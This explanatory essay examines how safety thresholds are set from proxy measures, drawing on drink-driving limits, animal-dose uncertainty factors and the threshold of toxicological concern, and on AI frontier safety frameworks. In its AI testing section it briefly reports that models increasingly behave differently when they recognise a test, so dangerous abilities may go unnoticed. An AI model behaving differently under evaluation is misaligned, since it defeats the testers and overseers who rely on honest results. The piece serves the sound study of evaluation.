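# Setting safety thresholds for AI capabilities from proxy tests and analogies

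## What a safety threshold is and the argument behind it

A safety threshold is a stated level of some quantity at which a restriction, safeguard or review begins to apply. Food regulators cap the pesticide residue that may stay on an apple. Car makers must keep the acceleration of a crash dummy's head under a certain value. Several AI companies have promised extra precautions once a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Regulators and companies don't wait to measure the harm itself in these cases, because deaths and cancers come too late to serve as a test, some disasters are too rare to count, and nobody is allowed to poison people to find the dose at which poisoning starts. They instead measure a proxy, which is an easier quantity to measure that they expect to change with the harm.

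The drink-driving limit is an everyday example. The harm is a crash, and the proxy is the concentration of alcohol in the driver's blood. At the roadside, police usually measure a second proxy, alcohol in the breath, and estimate the blood concentration from it. *Impact of a New Law to Reduce the Legal Blood Alcohol Concentration* describes this method as indirect but precise. Blood alcohol is strongly linked to crashes. In a review of research on alcohol limits, Fell and Voas put the risk of dying in a single-vehicle crash at 7 to 21 times the sober level for drivers with a blood alcohol concentration between 0.05% and 0.079%.

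Yet no single number follows from that evidence. Indiana set the first American limit in 1939 at 0.15%, other states began moving to 0.10% in the 1960s, and by 2004 every state had lowered its limit to 0.08%, according to *CDC Grand Rounds* (2014), a public-health review. In July 2026, *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed* (Sun, 2026) described a Singapore bill to cut the limit from 80 to 30 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, or from 0.08% to 0.03%. Singapore passed its new law four weeks later, according to *New traffic laws for drink driving and road safety* (Tan and Sun, 2026). Sweden's limit is 0.02% and Germany's is 0.05%. These limits differ even though alcohol is no more dangerous in one country than in another, and was no more dangerous in 2004 than in 1939. Over that period, researchers learned more about crashes, and legislators presumably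 became less willing to tolerate them. A limit of this kind always depends on both a measurement and a decision about how much harm to tolerate, and the number alone does not show which of the two caused it to change.

A hazard is "a potential source of harm", as defined by OPSS, the British product-safety regulator. Exposure is how much, how often and by what route someone comes into contact with the hazard. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A full bottle of whisky is a hazard, drinking from it before driving is exposure, and the risk depends on both. The glossary entry *hazard* from EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, makes the same distinction for a contaminant, whose risk depends on how much of it is in the food and how often people eat that food. Epidemiologists often use "risk" to mean only the probability, as HealthKnowledge's *Risk and hazard* explains,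 whereas the literature on AI thresholds normally includes severity as well.

### AI models and the four kinds of AI threshold

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers to fit patterns in data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Regulators are most concerned about general-purpose models, each of which can write code, answer questions about chemistry and carry out many other tasks. The most capable of these are called "frontier" models; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes those up to a year behind the best on a broad range of tests.

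An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people score AI models. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that the score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because reading it as ability assumes some theory of what ability at the task consists of.

A frontier safety policy, or frontier safety framework, is a company's published plan for managing the risks of its models as they grow more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These policies need thresholds because developers do not design a model's abilities one by one and can learn what it can do only by testing it, "and sometimes not even then" (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *Declare and Justify*).

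The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes four kinds of threshold.

A compute threshold applies to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count these operations fairly easily and forecast them before training begins. Compute is used as a measure because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. European Union law contains a compute threshold. However, better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and some very large models may have only harmless abilities. The brief therefore recommends using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

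A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or can help people do. One example in the brief is a model that gives clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Company policies use this kind of threshold most. Since the threshold is a description in words, testers also need a trigger score, the test result at which the developer treats the threshold as possibly reached. OpenAI's policy calls these scores "indicative thresholds". A capability threshold leaves out circumstances outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it, what else they can get hold of, and how well the targets can defend themselves.

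A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation regulators can work with limits like this because they have long records of failures and understand how aircraft fail, but AI has no comparable record. The name can mislead, since OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" for descriptions of capability.

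To set an outcome threshold, a developer starts with a result it regards as intolerable and works backwards to the scenarios that could produce it. Testers then ask whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. A capability threshold has a different trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking, which depends on what the model can do, with Google DeepMind's, which depends on additional expected harm, and concludes that the same model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

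Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Capability is closer than compute to what people care about, and risk is closer still, but each is harder to measure than the one before. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk they would accept, use that figure to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, at least until risk estimates improve.

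### The five premises

A limit on a proxy rests on an argument that anyone who stays below the limit is safe enough. This argument needs five premises, and the people who set limits rarely write it out.

1. The proxy moves with the harm of concern.
2. The test would have shown a problem had there been one.
3. The margin covers the difference between the test and the world.
4. The harm that remains is acceptable.
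5. People use the limit under the conditions for which its authors set it.

The closest parallel for AI is Barnett and Thiergart's list of the assumptions behind safety tests, which covers much of premises 1 to 3. They propose that regulators require developers to state and justify each assumption before relying on a test result. Unlike those premises, premise 4 can't be settled by any experiment. Premise 5 depends on what people do after testing.

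The premises also have to be judged together. A generous margin can make up for a modest error in the proxy or the test, but no margin can make up for a proxy that is unrelated to the harm. If a premise is false, the limit no longer gives a reason to expect safety. The true danger may be higher than the limit implies, or it may be lower, in which case the rule is needlessly strict. Later sections test the premises against the evidence from chemicals, cars and AI.

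Two invented cases show where the argument can fail. In the first, toxicologists feed a new food preservative to rats for ninety days and examine their livers. The highest dose without visible damage (the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL) is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The regulator divides this by the customary factor of 100 and sets the limit for people at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day. In the second, a company's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model could break into a well-defended corporate network unaided. Testers give a new model forty hacking exercises, and solving twenty would trigger the safeguards. The model solves twelve, so the company releases it without them.

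Suppose first that the preservative damages nerves and leaves the liver alone (premise 1). The toxicologists' liver measurements, however careful, then have no bearing on the harm that occurs. The hacking exercises have the same weakness if they consist of finding flaws in small programs, because a real intruder could get in by tricking an employee into giving up a password. Barnett and Thiergart state that failure on the proxy is reassuring only if success on the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is even one overlooked way to do the task without succeeding on the proxy, the condition fails. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the compute spent on a language model's initial training as an example of a proxy that can mislead in a similar way.

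A sound proxy does not help if the test is too weak to detect the problem (premise 2). IFST's *Food Risks vs. Hazards*, a food-science brief, points out that harm can be delayed or can build up over years of repeated exposure. A tumour that takes two years to grow will not appear in a ninety-day study. Rare harms can also be missed when groups are small. If a dose of the preservative injures one rat in fifty and each dose group has ten rats, the chance that the group shows no injury is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The toxicologists would then record a harmful dose as harmless.

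In AI testing, the matching problem is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra training and compute to bring out a model's best performance. Perhaps the model solved only twelve exercises because the testers gave it one attempt at each and no software tools. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) notes that web browsers, supporting software that lets a model act in many steps, and further training on chosen data can all improve results dramatically. A failure is therefore less conclusive than a success, because the testers may not have found the way to get the model to solve the exercise. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to behave differently when they recognise a test, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

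The margin is supposed to take care of whatever separates a good test from real life (premise 3). In the chemical case it is the factor of a hundred, which allows for people being more sensitive than rats and for some people being more sensitive than others. If the average adult were thirty times as sensitive as a rat, and infants five times as sensitive as adults, the combined difference would be 150 and the margin would be too small for infants. Drivers show that such differences are real. At blood alcohol levels between 0.05% and 0.08%, crash risk rises about twice as much for Belgians aged 18 to 25 as for older drivers, according to the country's mobility minister, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Belgium to introduce a near-zero alcohol tolerance for new drivers in 2027* (2026). The Belgian government is responding with a lower limit for anyone who has held a licence for less than three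 years. (The newspaper prints the figures ten times too high, apparently because Belgium counts in grams per litre.)

For the AI model, the margin is the distance between the trigger score and the ability that the company fears. Real intruders may have months to work and may combine the model with their own skill. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that performance in actual use could be significantly higher than in a controlled test. The width of the margin is also hard to know, because test scores do not measure ability the way doses measure the amount of a substance. A model that solves twelve exercises does not have 60% of the ability of one that solves twenty, in any sense that would let a company divide by a hundred. When a company relies on warning signs to appear before the dangerous ability does, the margin also has to last until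 the next round of testing.

Suppose that all the measurements are right, and that the preservative at the permitted dose makes one person in a million ill. Whether that is acceptable (premise 4) depends partly on what the preservative is for. Nitrates in hot dogs carry some risk, but the Center for Research on Ingredient Safety's *What is risk* defends small regulated amounts because removing them would cause more food poisoning. The same risk would be much harder to defend in a dye. Similarly, the company would have to say how much additional damage from hacking it accepts in return for the benefits of releasing its AI model. Its trigger score doesn't include that figure. Setting a level of risk requires both a severity and a probability. OpenAI's policy describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers'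 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 0% for having a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because the policy attaches no probabilities to specific risks.

A limit can also be correct when it is set and fail later because people use the product differently (premise 5). Bitter apricot kernels release hydrogen cyanide when chewed. BfR, the German risk-assessment institute, expects no harm to people who follow the consumption instructions (*Why a tiger is a hazard but not necessarily a risk*), but that reassurance covers only those people. In the invented case, the regulator assumed that the preservative would go into one kind of bread. If bakers and butchers then add it to a dozen foods, a person can exceed the daily limit without eating anything unusual.

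The AI company tested a model that it meant to offer through its own website, where it could watch for abuse and close accounts. A year later it published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download a copy, retrain it and remove the safety features. The model's score was still twelve out of forty, even though access to it had changed. Anterola and colleagues account for such changes in access by multiplying expected harm by a factor, which they set at 1 for public access through a developer's service, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for published weights. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that many company policies concentrate on what a model can do (the hazard, in chemical safety terms) and examine the setting of its use (the exposure) less systematically.

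## From animal doses to human limits

Since the 1950s, toxicologists have set many limits for chemicals in food as in the invented preservative case, by dividing the NOAEL from an animal study by a number, usually 100. They have done this for so many substances that they can check, at least roughly, how often the animal test misses something (premise 2) and how often a hundredfold margin is too narrow (premise 3).

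### The calculation

In a feeding study, a control group of animals gets ordinary food and each of several other groups gets the substance at a different dose. After some weeks or years, toxicologists weigh the animals, test their blood, examine their organs under a microscope and compare each group with the controls. *Principles of Food Safety and Toxicological Risk Assessment* (Rivera-González, Petrick and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with doses of 1, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The animals on 100 milligrams show signs of liver damage and those on 30 show none, so the NOAEL is 30. The study tested no dose between 30 and 100, so harm might begin at 35 milligrams or at 95.

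Assessors then use the NOAEL as the point of departure. Dividing this NOAEL of 30 by an uncertainty factor of 100 gives 0.3 milligrams per kilogram per day, which becomes the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for a lifetime "without appreciable risk". Finally, assessors compare this figure with what people actually eat. They multiply the concentration of the substance in each food by the amount of that food in the diet, often for a heavy consumer (someone at the 90th or 95th percentile) as well as the average one. If even the heavy consumer stays below the acceptable daily intake, the substance passes.

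All this assumes that the substance is harmless below some dose. Regulators calculate differently for substances they assume have no harmless dose, including many carcinogens.

Soy leghemoglobin is a good example because the numbers are public and the result is close. It is a protein from the roots of soy plants that contains heme, the iron compound that gives cooked meat much of its flavour. The American company Impossible Foods makes it in genetically modified yeast for plant-based burgers. *Safety Evaluation of Soy Leghemoglobin Protein Preparation Derived From Pichia pastoris* (2018), by Fraser, Shitut and colleagues from the company and a testing laboratory, describes a 28-day study of 80 rats. Each dose group had ten males and ten females, and the feed was meant to deliver 0, 250, 500 or 750 milligrams of leghemoglobin per kilogram per day. The researchers attributed no harm to the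 protein at any dose, so the NOAEL was the top dose, 750. Dividing by 100 gives a limit of 7.5 milligrams per kilogram per day.

To estimate intake, Fraser and colleagues started from the 59 grams of beef that an average American eats per day, of which about 42%, or 25 grams, is ground beef. If the company's product replaced all of that ground beef and contained leghemoglobin at the maximum level of 0.8%, the average person would eat 200 milligrams of leghemoglobin a day. Guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommend doubling the average to estimate a heavy consumer's intake. This gives 400 milligrams, or 6.67 milligrams per kilogram for a person weighing 60 kilograms, which is slightly below 7.5.

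The result depends on several choices that have little to do with how toxic the protein is. The laboratory's highest dose in an earlier 14-day trial was 500 milligrams. If it had stopped there again, the NOAEL would have been 500 and the limit 5, and the protein would have failed. The rats also ate slightly less than planned (702 milligrams for males and 718 for females), which would lower the limit to about 7.

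The intake figure is cautious in one way, because the American ground beef market is about 500 times as large as the market for all meat and poultry substitutes, but it is less cautious for someone who eats the burgers often. A limit of 7.5 milligrams per kilogram allows a 60-kilogram person 450 milligrams of leghemoglobin a day. That amount is in 56 grams of product at the maximum concentration, or half of a quarter-pound patty. Eating a whole patty every day would put that person at twice the limit.

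The length of the study also matters, because people may eat the product for decades and the rats ate it for four weeks. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) lists an additional factor of 6 that the European Chemicals Agency recommends for studies this short, which would cut the leghemoglobin limit to 1.25. The FDA once went further, according to *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors* (Dourson and Stara, 1983). Without lifetime studies, it divided the animal dose by 1,000 if it had shorter studies in two species and by 2,000 if it had them in only one. Either rule would put the heavy consumer of leghemoglobin well over the limit.

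A longer study would probably also have found nothing, because simulated stomach fluid readily digests the protein and its heme is identical to the heme in beef. But these reasons are not part of the calculation, so comparing 7.5 with 6.67 would not reassure anyone who doubted them.

### Finding no harm in a small sample

The sum for the preservative's ten rats works for any injury rate *p* and any group size *n*: the chance of seeing no injury is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find out what a clean result rules out, a statistician looks for the injury rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

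(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 50 animals this gives 5.8%, so a toxicologist who finds no harm in any of them can conclude with 95% confidence only that the dose harms fewer than about 6% of such animals.

| Animals in the group, none harmed | Highest true rate of harm still compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
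| 1,000 | 0.3% |

When no animal in a group is harmed, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3 divided by the number of animals. To show that a dose harms fewer than one in 100,000, a laboratory would need around 300,000 animals per group, with none harmed. The leghemoglobin study had 20 rats at each dose, so on its own it could not exclude an injury that affects one rat in eight.

These figures apply to injuries that an animal either has or does not have. Small groups are better at detecting changes in quantities such as body weight, because a chemical that slightly shifts every animal's weight will shift the group's average. Small groups also sometimes produce false alarms. The first leghemoglobin study found signs of a possible change in the females' reproductive cycle, so the laboratory ran a second study with 15 females per group and found the treated females comparable to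 the controls.

In practice some untreated animals fall ill too, and toxicologists usually ask whether a dosed group did significantly worse than the controls. With this test, small studies tend to produce higher NOAELs. For the same four doses as before, suppose the true rate of liver damage is zero in the controls and at 1 milligram, 10% at 30, 30% at 100 and 60% at 300, and that each group shows exactly the expected number of cases.

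With ten animals per group, the toxicologists see one damaged liver at 30 milligrams, three at 100 and six at 300. On a common statistical test (Fisher's exact test, one-sided), a group needs at least four damaged livers, compared with none in ten controls, to reach significance at the 5% level. Only the 300-milligram group does, so the NOAEL is 100 milligrams, even though three of the ten animals at that dose have liver damage.

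With fifty animals per group, five cases are enough. The 30-milligram group has exactly five, so the NOAEL falls to 1 milligram. The small study's limit for the same chemical is a hundred times as high, partly because nobody tested a dose between 1 and 30. A sensible toxicologist would worry about three damaged livers in ten whatever the test result, and official definitions of the NOAEL allow that kind of judgement. But one damaged liver in ten is much easier to put down to chance.

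Martin and colleagues cite cases in which the dose at the NOAEL affected as many as 25% of animals or changed a measurement by a similar amount. EFSA has used estimates that put the upper bound on the additional risk at a typical NOAEL close to 10%. The members of the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government on chemicals in food and consumer products, say that nobody in their field assumes a NOAEL to be a dose without any effect, even though the name suggests this. One drawback of the method is that a manufacturer that pays for a bigger and better study can expect a stricter limit.

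### The benchmark dose

In 1984 K. S. Crump proposed a different point of departure, the benchmark dose. The toxicologist first chooses a small effect, such as damage in an additional 10% of animals, instead of looking for a dose with no significant effect. The toxicologist then fits a curve to the results from all the dose groups, and the benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches the chosen effect. Because the fit is uncertain, the toxicologist normally divides the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose, the BMDL, by the uncertainty factor.

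In the liver example, the small study and the large one would both give a benchmark dose of about 30 milligrams, since both find damage in a tenth of the animals at that dose. But the curve is less precise with ten animals per group than with fifty, so the small study would have a BMDL further below 30 and lead to a stricter limit. With this method, the manufacturer benefits from testing more animals. The benchmark dose can also fall between the doses the laboratory tested, whereas a NOAEL has to be one of them.

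Regulators adopted the method slowly, as the Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) recounts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first safe dose calculated in this way, for methylmercury, in 1995. EFSA recommended the method in 2005 for substances that both damage DNA and cause cancer, and extended it to chemicals in food generally in 2009. Both agencies now prefer it to the NOAEL where the data allow, as do the two expert bodies that assess food additives and pesticide residues for the United Nations. EFSA has used it for substances including nickel and perchlorate (Rivera-González et al.).

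EFSA and the EPA apply the benchmark dose method differently. For a continuous measurement such as organ weight, EFSA's default is the dose that causes a 5% change, while the EPA defines the change relative to the normal variation among animals. EFSA averages over many candidate curves, and the EPA generally picks the one that fits best. Competent assessors can therefore get different limits from the same animal data, depending on which agency's approach they follow.

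Partly for this reason, the Committee on Toxicity recommended that the benchmark dose complement the NOAEL rather than replace it. Its members also worried that assessors would favour data that fit a curve neatly over more informative data, and that people would run the software without understanding it. Many older studies have too few dose groups for a good fit. Leghemoglobin is the most extreme case because it had no effect at any dose, so there is no rising curve to fit.

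The benchmark dose is defined by an explicit effect size, but that effect is not necessarily small. In a large set of American studies of continuous measurements, the BMDL for a 5% change was on average close to the NOAEL, though the two differed by up to a factor of ten in individual data sets. With either method, the point of departure may be a dose that harms several animals in a hundred. The uncertainty factor has to be large enough to bring that dose down to a limit that is far safer for the public.

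If harm fell in proportion to dose, dividing the dose by 100 would turn a 10% risk into a risk of one in 1,000, before any allowance for people being more sensitive than rats. For most chemicals, toxicologists expect harm to fall faster than that at low doses. They cannot confirm this by experiment, because curves that fit the measured doses equally well can differ enormously in the risk they predict at the doses people eat.

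### How the factor came to be 100

The factor of 100 goes back to a 1954 paper by Arnold Lehman and O. G. Fitzhugh of the FDA. According to Dourson and Stara, Lehman and Fitzhugh wanted to allow for differences between species, differences among individuals, some people being ill while laboratory animals are healthy, and the possibility that the many chemicals in a normal diet strengthen each other's effects. They mentioned that people were four to ten times as sensitive as dogs or rats to arsenic or fluorine in food. But they did not derive 100 from a calculation, and Martin and colleagues describe the number as arbitrary.

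Three years later, in June 1957, a joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies met in Geneva and accepted a factor of 100 as an adequate margin "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee can only make recommendations, but the World Health Organization's *Principles for the Safety Assessment of Food Additives and Contaminants in Food* (1987) says it has probably done more for national food regulation in this area than any other international body. The committee added two reasons to the American list: the small number of test animals compared with the number of people exposed, and the difficulty of estimating how much people eat.

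The unit of dose also changed, while the factor stayed at 100. Lehman and Fitzhugh had expressed the animals' dose as a concentration in the feed, but the 1957 committee expressed it per kilogram of body weight. A laboratory rat eats about 8% of its body weight in a day, which for a 60-kilogram person would be about 5 kilograms of food. Rats therefore take in much more of a chemical per kilogram of body weight than people eating food with the same concentration, so dividing by 100 gives a more lenient limit with the newer unit than with the older one.

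During the 1970s and early 1980s, toxicologists came to explain the factor of 100 as 10 times 10, with one 10 for differences between species and the other for differences among people. This explanation assigned the whole factor to two of the original reasons for it, leaving nothing for small studies, errors in estimating intake, or mixtures.

In 1981 the international panel on pesticide residues considered whether to allow for mixtures of pesticides that act together, and decided that its general principles need not change. It reasoned that pesticides might interact with anything else people swallow, so there was no special reason to single out their interactions with each other; that very few data existed; and that the available tests were of little use for setting daily limits. As Martin and colleagues point out, the panel did not argue that the factor of 100 was already large enough to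 cover such interactions.

In the early 1990s, the British toxicologist Andrew Renwick further split each factor of 10 into 4 for toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical) and 2.5 for toxicodynamics (how strongly the tissues react to the amount that reaches them). The two parts multiply to 10.

Renwick had some data to support these numbers, but not much. He looked at an artificial sweetener and six drugs to estimate how much toxicokinetics differs among people. In five of the seven, the standard deviation among healthy adults was no more than 80% of the average, which would put the top 1% of people at about 2.9 times the average. He chose 4 to be cautious. His figures for toxicodynamics would have supported a value higher than 2.5. He conceded that the limited data on differences between species could justify a full factor of 10 for toxicokinetics alone.

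He still kept the total at 100, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" In 1994 the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted a version that split the human factor into 3.2 and 3.2.

Fitting the parts to the total let assessors replace one part at a time with a measurement. If researchers show that people clear a chemical from the body as fast as rats do, the 4 becomes 1 and the factor drops to 25. A measurement can also raise the factor. But the parts aren't independent evidence that 100 is the right total, since Renwick chose them to multiply to it.

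### Whether 100 is enough

Critics often say the factor of 100 is far too cautious. If one factor of 10 covers the worst difference between species and the other covers the worst difference among people, a chemical would need the full 100 only if it were extreme in both respects, which should be rare.

Dourson and Stara, who worked at the EPA, collected data that give this view some support. To test the allowance for differences among individuals, they used 490 experiments on lethal doses in rats to calculate how much a dose that kills half the rats would have to be reduced to kill only about one in 1,000. The factor was 2.4 for a chemical with the average dose-response slope, and less than 10 for 92% of the chemicals.

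They used body size to assess the factor of 10 for differences between species. Small animals generally tolerate more of a chemical per kilogram than large ones. If sensitivity follows the body's surface area, a person is about six times as sensitive as a rat, so a factor of 10 covers the difference with some margin. The additional factor of 10 that regulators sometimes apply for short studies also seemed larger than usually necessary. In 52 comparisons of studies lasting about three months with studies lasting two years, the harmful or harmless dose found in the longer study was lower by a factor of 2 or less in more than half the cases, and by a factor of less than 10 in 96%.

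Martin and colleagues reply that neither factor of 10 was ever a worst case. Renwick called his defaults "adequate". In the 490 experiments, a factor of 10 was too small for 8% of the chemicals, even though the subjects were laboratory rats, which differ from one another much less than people do. Dourson and Stara had made the same point about rats, and thought a range of 18 to 30 might be more accurate for people.

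Average differences between species are reassuring, but the differences for individual chemicals can be much larger. Rats tolerated a group of poisonous metals about 12 times as well as people did on average, but the ratio for individual metals ranged from 2.5 to 152. For long-term doses of a few pesticides, the average ratio was only 2.9. The lethal dose of the most toxic dioxin differs by a factor of up to 10,000 even between two rodents, hamsters and guinea pigs. Volunteers in a few first trials of new drugs have also been injured because of unexpected differences between species. For mice, body size alone accounts for a factor of about 7, which leaves little of the factor of 10 allowed for species differences to cover effects specific to the chemical.

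The evidence on people comes mostly from drug studies. Renwick and a colleague estimated that the factor of 10 would fail to protect 162 in a million healthy adults because they are too sensitive. A proposed definition of an acceptable limit allows fewer than 10 in a million to be unprotected across the whole population, including the old and the sick.

Genes can widen the range. Some people have an inactive form of a liver enzyme called CYP2D6, which breaks down many drugs. Protecting 99% of them would take a factor of 52 for toxicokinetics, compared with the standard 3.2. The real gap is sometimes smaller, because the body may have other ways to clear the same chemical. Age can matter too. Adults cleared a third of 24 drugs more than 3.2 times as fast as newborns did. But children are not always more sensitive. In a review of cancer studies in rodents, younger animals were more susceptible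 in 37% of studies and older ones in 53%.

Several groups have tried to combine the two kinds of difference by treating each as a distribution of possible values and multiplying the distributions instead of the two 10s. Depending on their data and the shapes they assumed for the distributions, they found that 100 would be too small for under 5% to nearly 40% of chemicals tested in rodents. Martin and colleagues consider one of these analyses the best founded because it used real data on people and corrected for body size. They calculate from it that 100 is too small for 15 to 20% of chemicals tested in rats, without counting especially sensitive groups of people.

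These data have serious weaknesses. Most of the comparisons between animals and people involve cancer drugs, which doctors usually inject for short periods into very ill patients. Martin and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether this makes the estimates too high or too low for a food additive. Still, toxicologists can compare their margin with hundreds of measured ratios, which AI developers cannot yet do for the buffers around their test scores.

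The evidence favours Martin and colleagues on the narrow question. The factor of 100 is a reasonable allowance for most chemicals but too small for a substantial minority, so it is wrong to treat it as a worst case. Many people eat far less of a substance than the limit allows, and the highest harmless dose in animals may be well above the NOAEL, as it may be for leghemoglobin, so this does not mean that a fifth of permitted additives are making people ill.

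Some of the disagreement is also about how many exceptions to accept, which is not a question of toxicology. A factor that is large enough for 92% of chemicals can look like a success or a failure depending on the answer. California, for example, divides the NOAEL by 1,000 for reproductive harm, and no other jurisdiction has followed it.

The limits are harder to defend for mixtures, because the people who set them no longer claim to allow for mixtures. If 100 chemicals each independently harmed one person in 10,000, together they would harm about one in 100. In mammals, though, chemicals often seem to act as if each were a further dose of the others. Ten such chemicals, each at a fifth of its own harmless dose, would amount to twice a harmless dose, although each would pass its test. Martin and colleagues recommend that regulators consider an additional margin for mixtures by default, until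 they know more about what people are exposed to and how the chemicals act.

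## Limits based on similar substances, other species and physical models

In a feeding study, rats eat the same substance that people will eat. Assessors often lack such direct evidence. Many trace chemicals in food have never been tested on animals, no person has taken a new drug before its first human trial, and researchers cannot crash a car with a living driver to find out whether the crash is fatal. Assessors then have to use evidence from something similar, such as a related chemical, a monkey or a crash-test dummy. Premise 1, that the proxy moves with the harm, depends on how similar the substitute is to what it stands for.

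An analogy between a stand-in and a person is sound if it meets three conditions. The harm should arise in the same way in both, assessors should have a way to convert a result for the stand-in into a prediction for the person, and someone should have compared such predictions with what happened to real people. The drink-driving limit does well on all three, because alcohol impairs a volunteer in a laboratory much as it impairs a driver, blood concentration measures the dose in both, and crash records show whether the predictions were right. The same conditions apply to the proxy tasks that AI developers use in place of dangerous ones.

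### Untested chemicals

Flavourings, breakdown products of pesticides and impurities in food additives often occur in food in very small amounts, and assessors may have almost no toxicity data on them. If they know a substance's chemical structure and can estimate how much of it people eat, they can use the threshold of toxicological concern, a limit on daily intake that comes from tests on other chemicals. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets out EFSA's version.

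The method starts with 33 questions, mostly about structure, that Cramer, Ford and Hall devised to sort chemicals into three classes. Class I contains structurally simple chemicals that the body breaks down efficiently, including common carbohydrates. Class II chemicals have less innocuous structures, but without the features that suggest toxicity. Class III chemicals have structures that give no strong reason to presume safety or that suggest significant toxicity.

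The limits date from 1996, according to *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety*. Munro and co-workers collected 2,941 results from animal studies of 613 chemicals. They divided the results of shorter studies by three and kept the lowest NOAEL for each chemical. For each class, they found the 5th percentile, which is the NOAEL that 95% of the chemicals exceed. They divided it by the usual safety factor of 100 and calculated the daily limit for a person weighing 60 kilograms.

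| Class | Chemicals tested | 5th-percentile NOAEL (mg per kg per day) | Limit (µg per kg per day) | Limit per person (µg per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 137 | 3 | 30 | 1,800 |
| II | 28 | 0.9 | 9 | 540 |
| III | 448 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 90 |

An untested Class III substance therefore passes if people eat less than 90 micrograms of it a day. If people eat more, assessors need another method to decide whether it is harmful.

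The limit is based on the 5th percentile of the Class III NOAELs, so about 22 of the 448 Class III chemicals had a lower NOAEL. An untested substance like those 22 would have a margin smaller than 100, and one with a NOAEL a tenth of the 5th percentile would have a margin of 10. The method requires the new chemical to come from the same sort of population as the 613 tested chemicals, but not to resemble any particular one of them.

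That assumption fails for some groups. Organophosphates, a family of chemicals that includes many insecticides, had a 5th-percentile NOAEL about ten times lower than other nerve poisons. EFSA therefore gives them and the related carbamates their own limit of 18 micrograms a day. The limit for substances that may damage DNA is 0.15 micrograms a day and is based on cancer data. Patlewicz, Worth and colleagues (2022), in *Advances and Refinements in the Development and Application*, describe this approach as starting from an additional lifetime risk of one in a million.

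Structure is also an imperfect guide to toxicity. When Cramer, Ford and Hall tried their questions on 81 chemicals, Class I generally had higher NOAELs than Class III, but the ranges overlapped. Programmers who later automated the questions added five rules because the original ones had put several chemicals with low NOAELs into Class I or II. The Class II limit is the least reliable of the three because it is based on 28 chemicals, so the 5th percentile depends mostly on the one or two most toxic. In 2012 EFSA recommended treating Class II chemicals as Class III, but it returned to the separate limit after a workshop with the World Health Organization.

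As a partial check, *Threshold of Toxicological Concern* repeats the calculation for Class III chemicals that cause cancer without damaging DNA, and gets a limit of 2 micrograms per kilogram per day, close to Munro's 1.5. But this only compares animal data with other animal data. *Developing an internal threshold of toxicological concern (iTTC)* shows that the data for 489 of the 613 chemicals came from rats, and the rest from mice, hamsters and rabbits. The calculation accounts for people only through the factor of 100, so any weakness in that factor is also a weakness in the method.

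The UN's expert committee on food additives goes further for flavourings. At the last step of its procedure, a flavouring with too little data to pass any earlier step can still pass if people consume no more than 1.5 micrograms of it a day. The committee took this figure from an analysis of known carcinogens that used several cautious assumptions. EFSA's flavourings panel doesn't use this step. In *Scientific Opinion on Flavouring Group Evaluation 57, Revision 1 (FGE.57Rev1)*, Silano, Bolognesi and colleagues (2017) explain that the panel does this because it follows an opinion of the Scientific Committee on Food, which advised the European Commission before EFSA existed. A flavouring that reaches the end of the European procedure without adequate data therefore needs new data, however little of it people eat.

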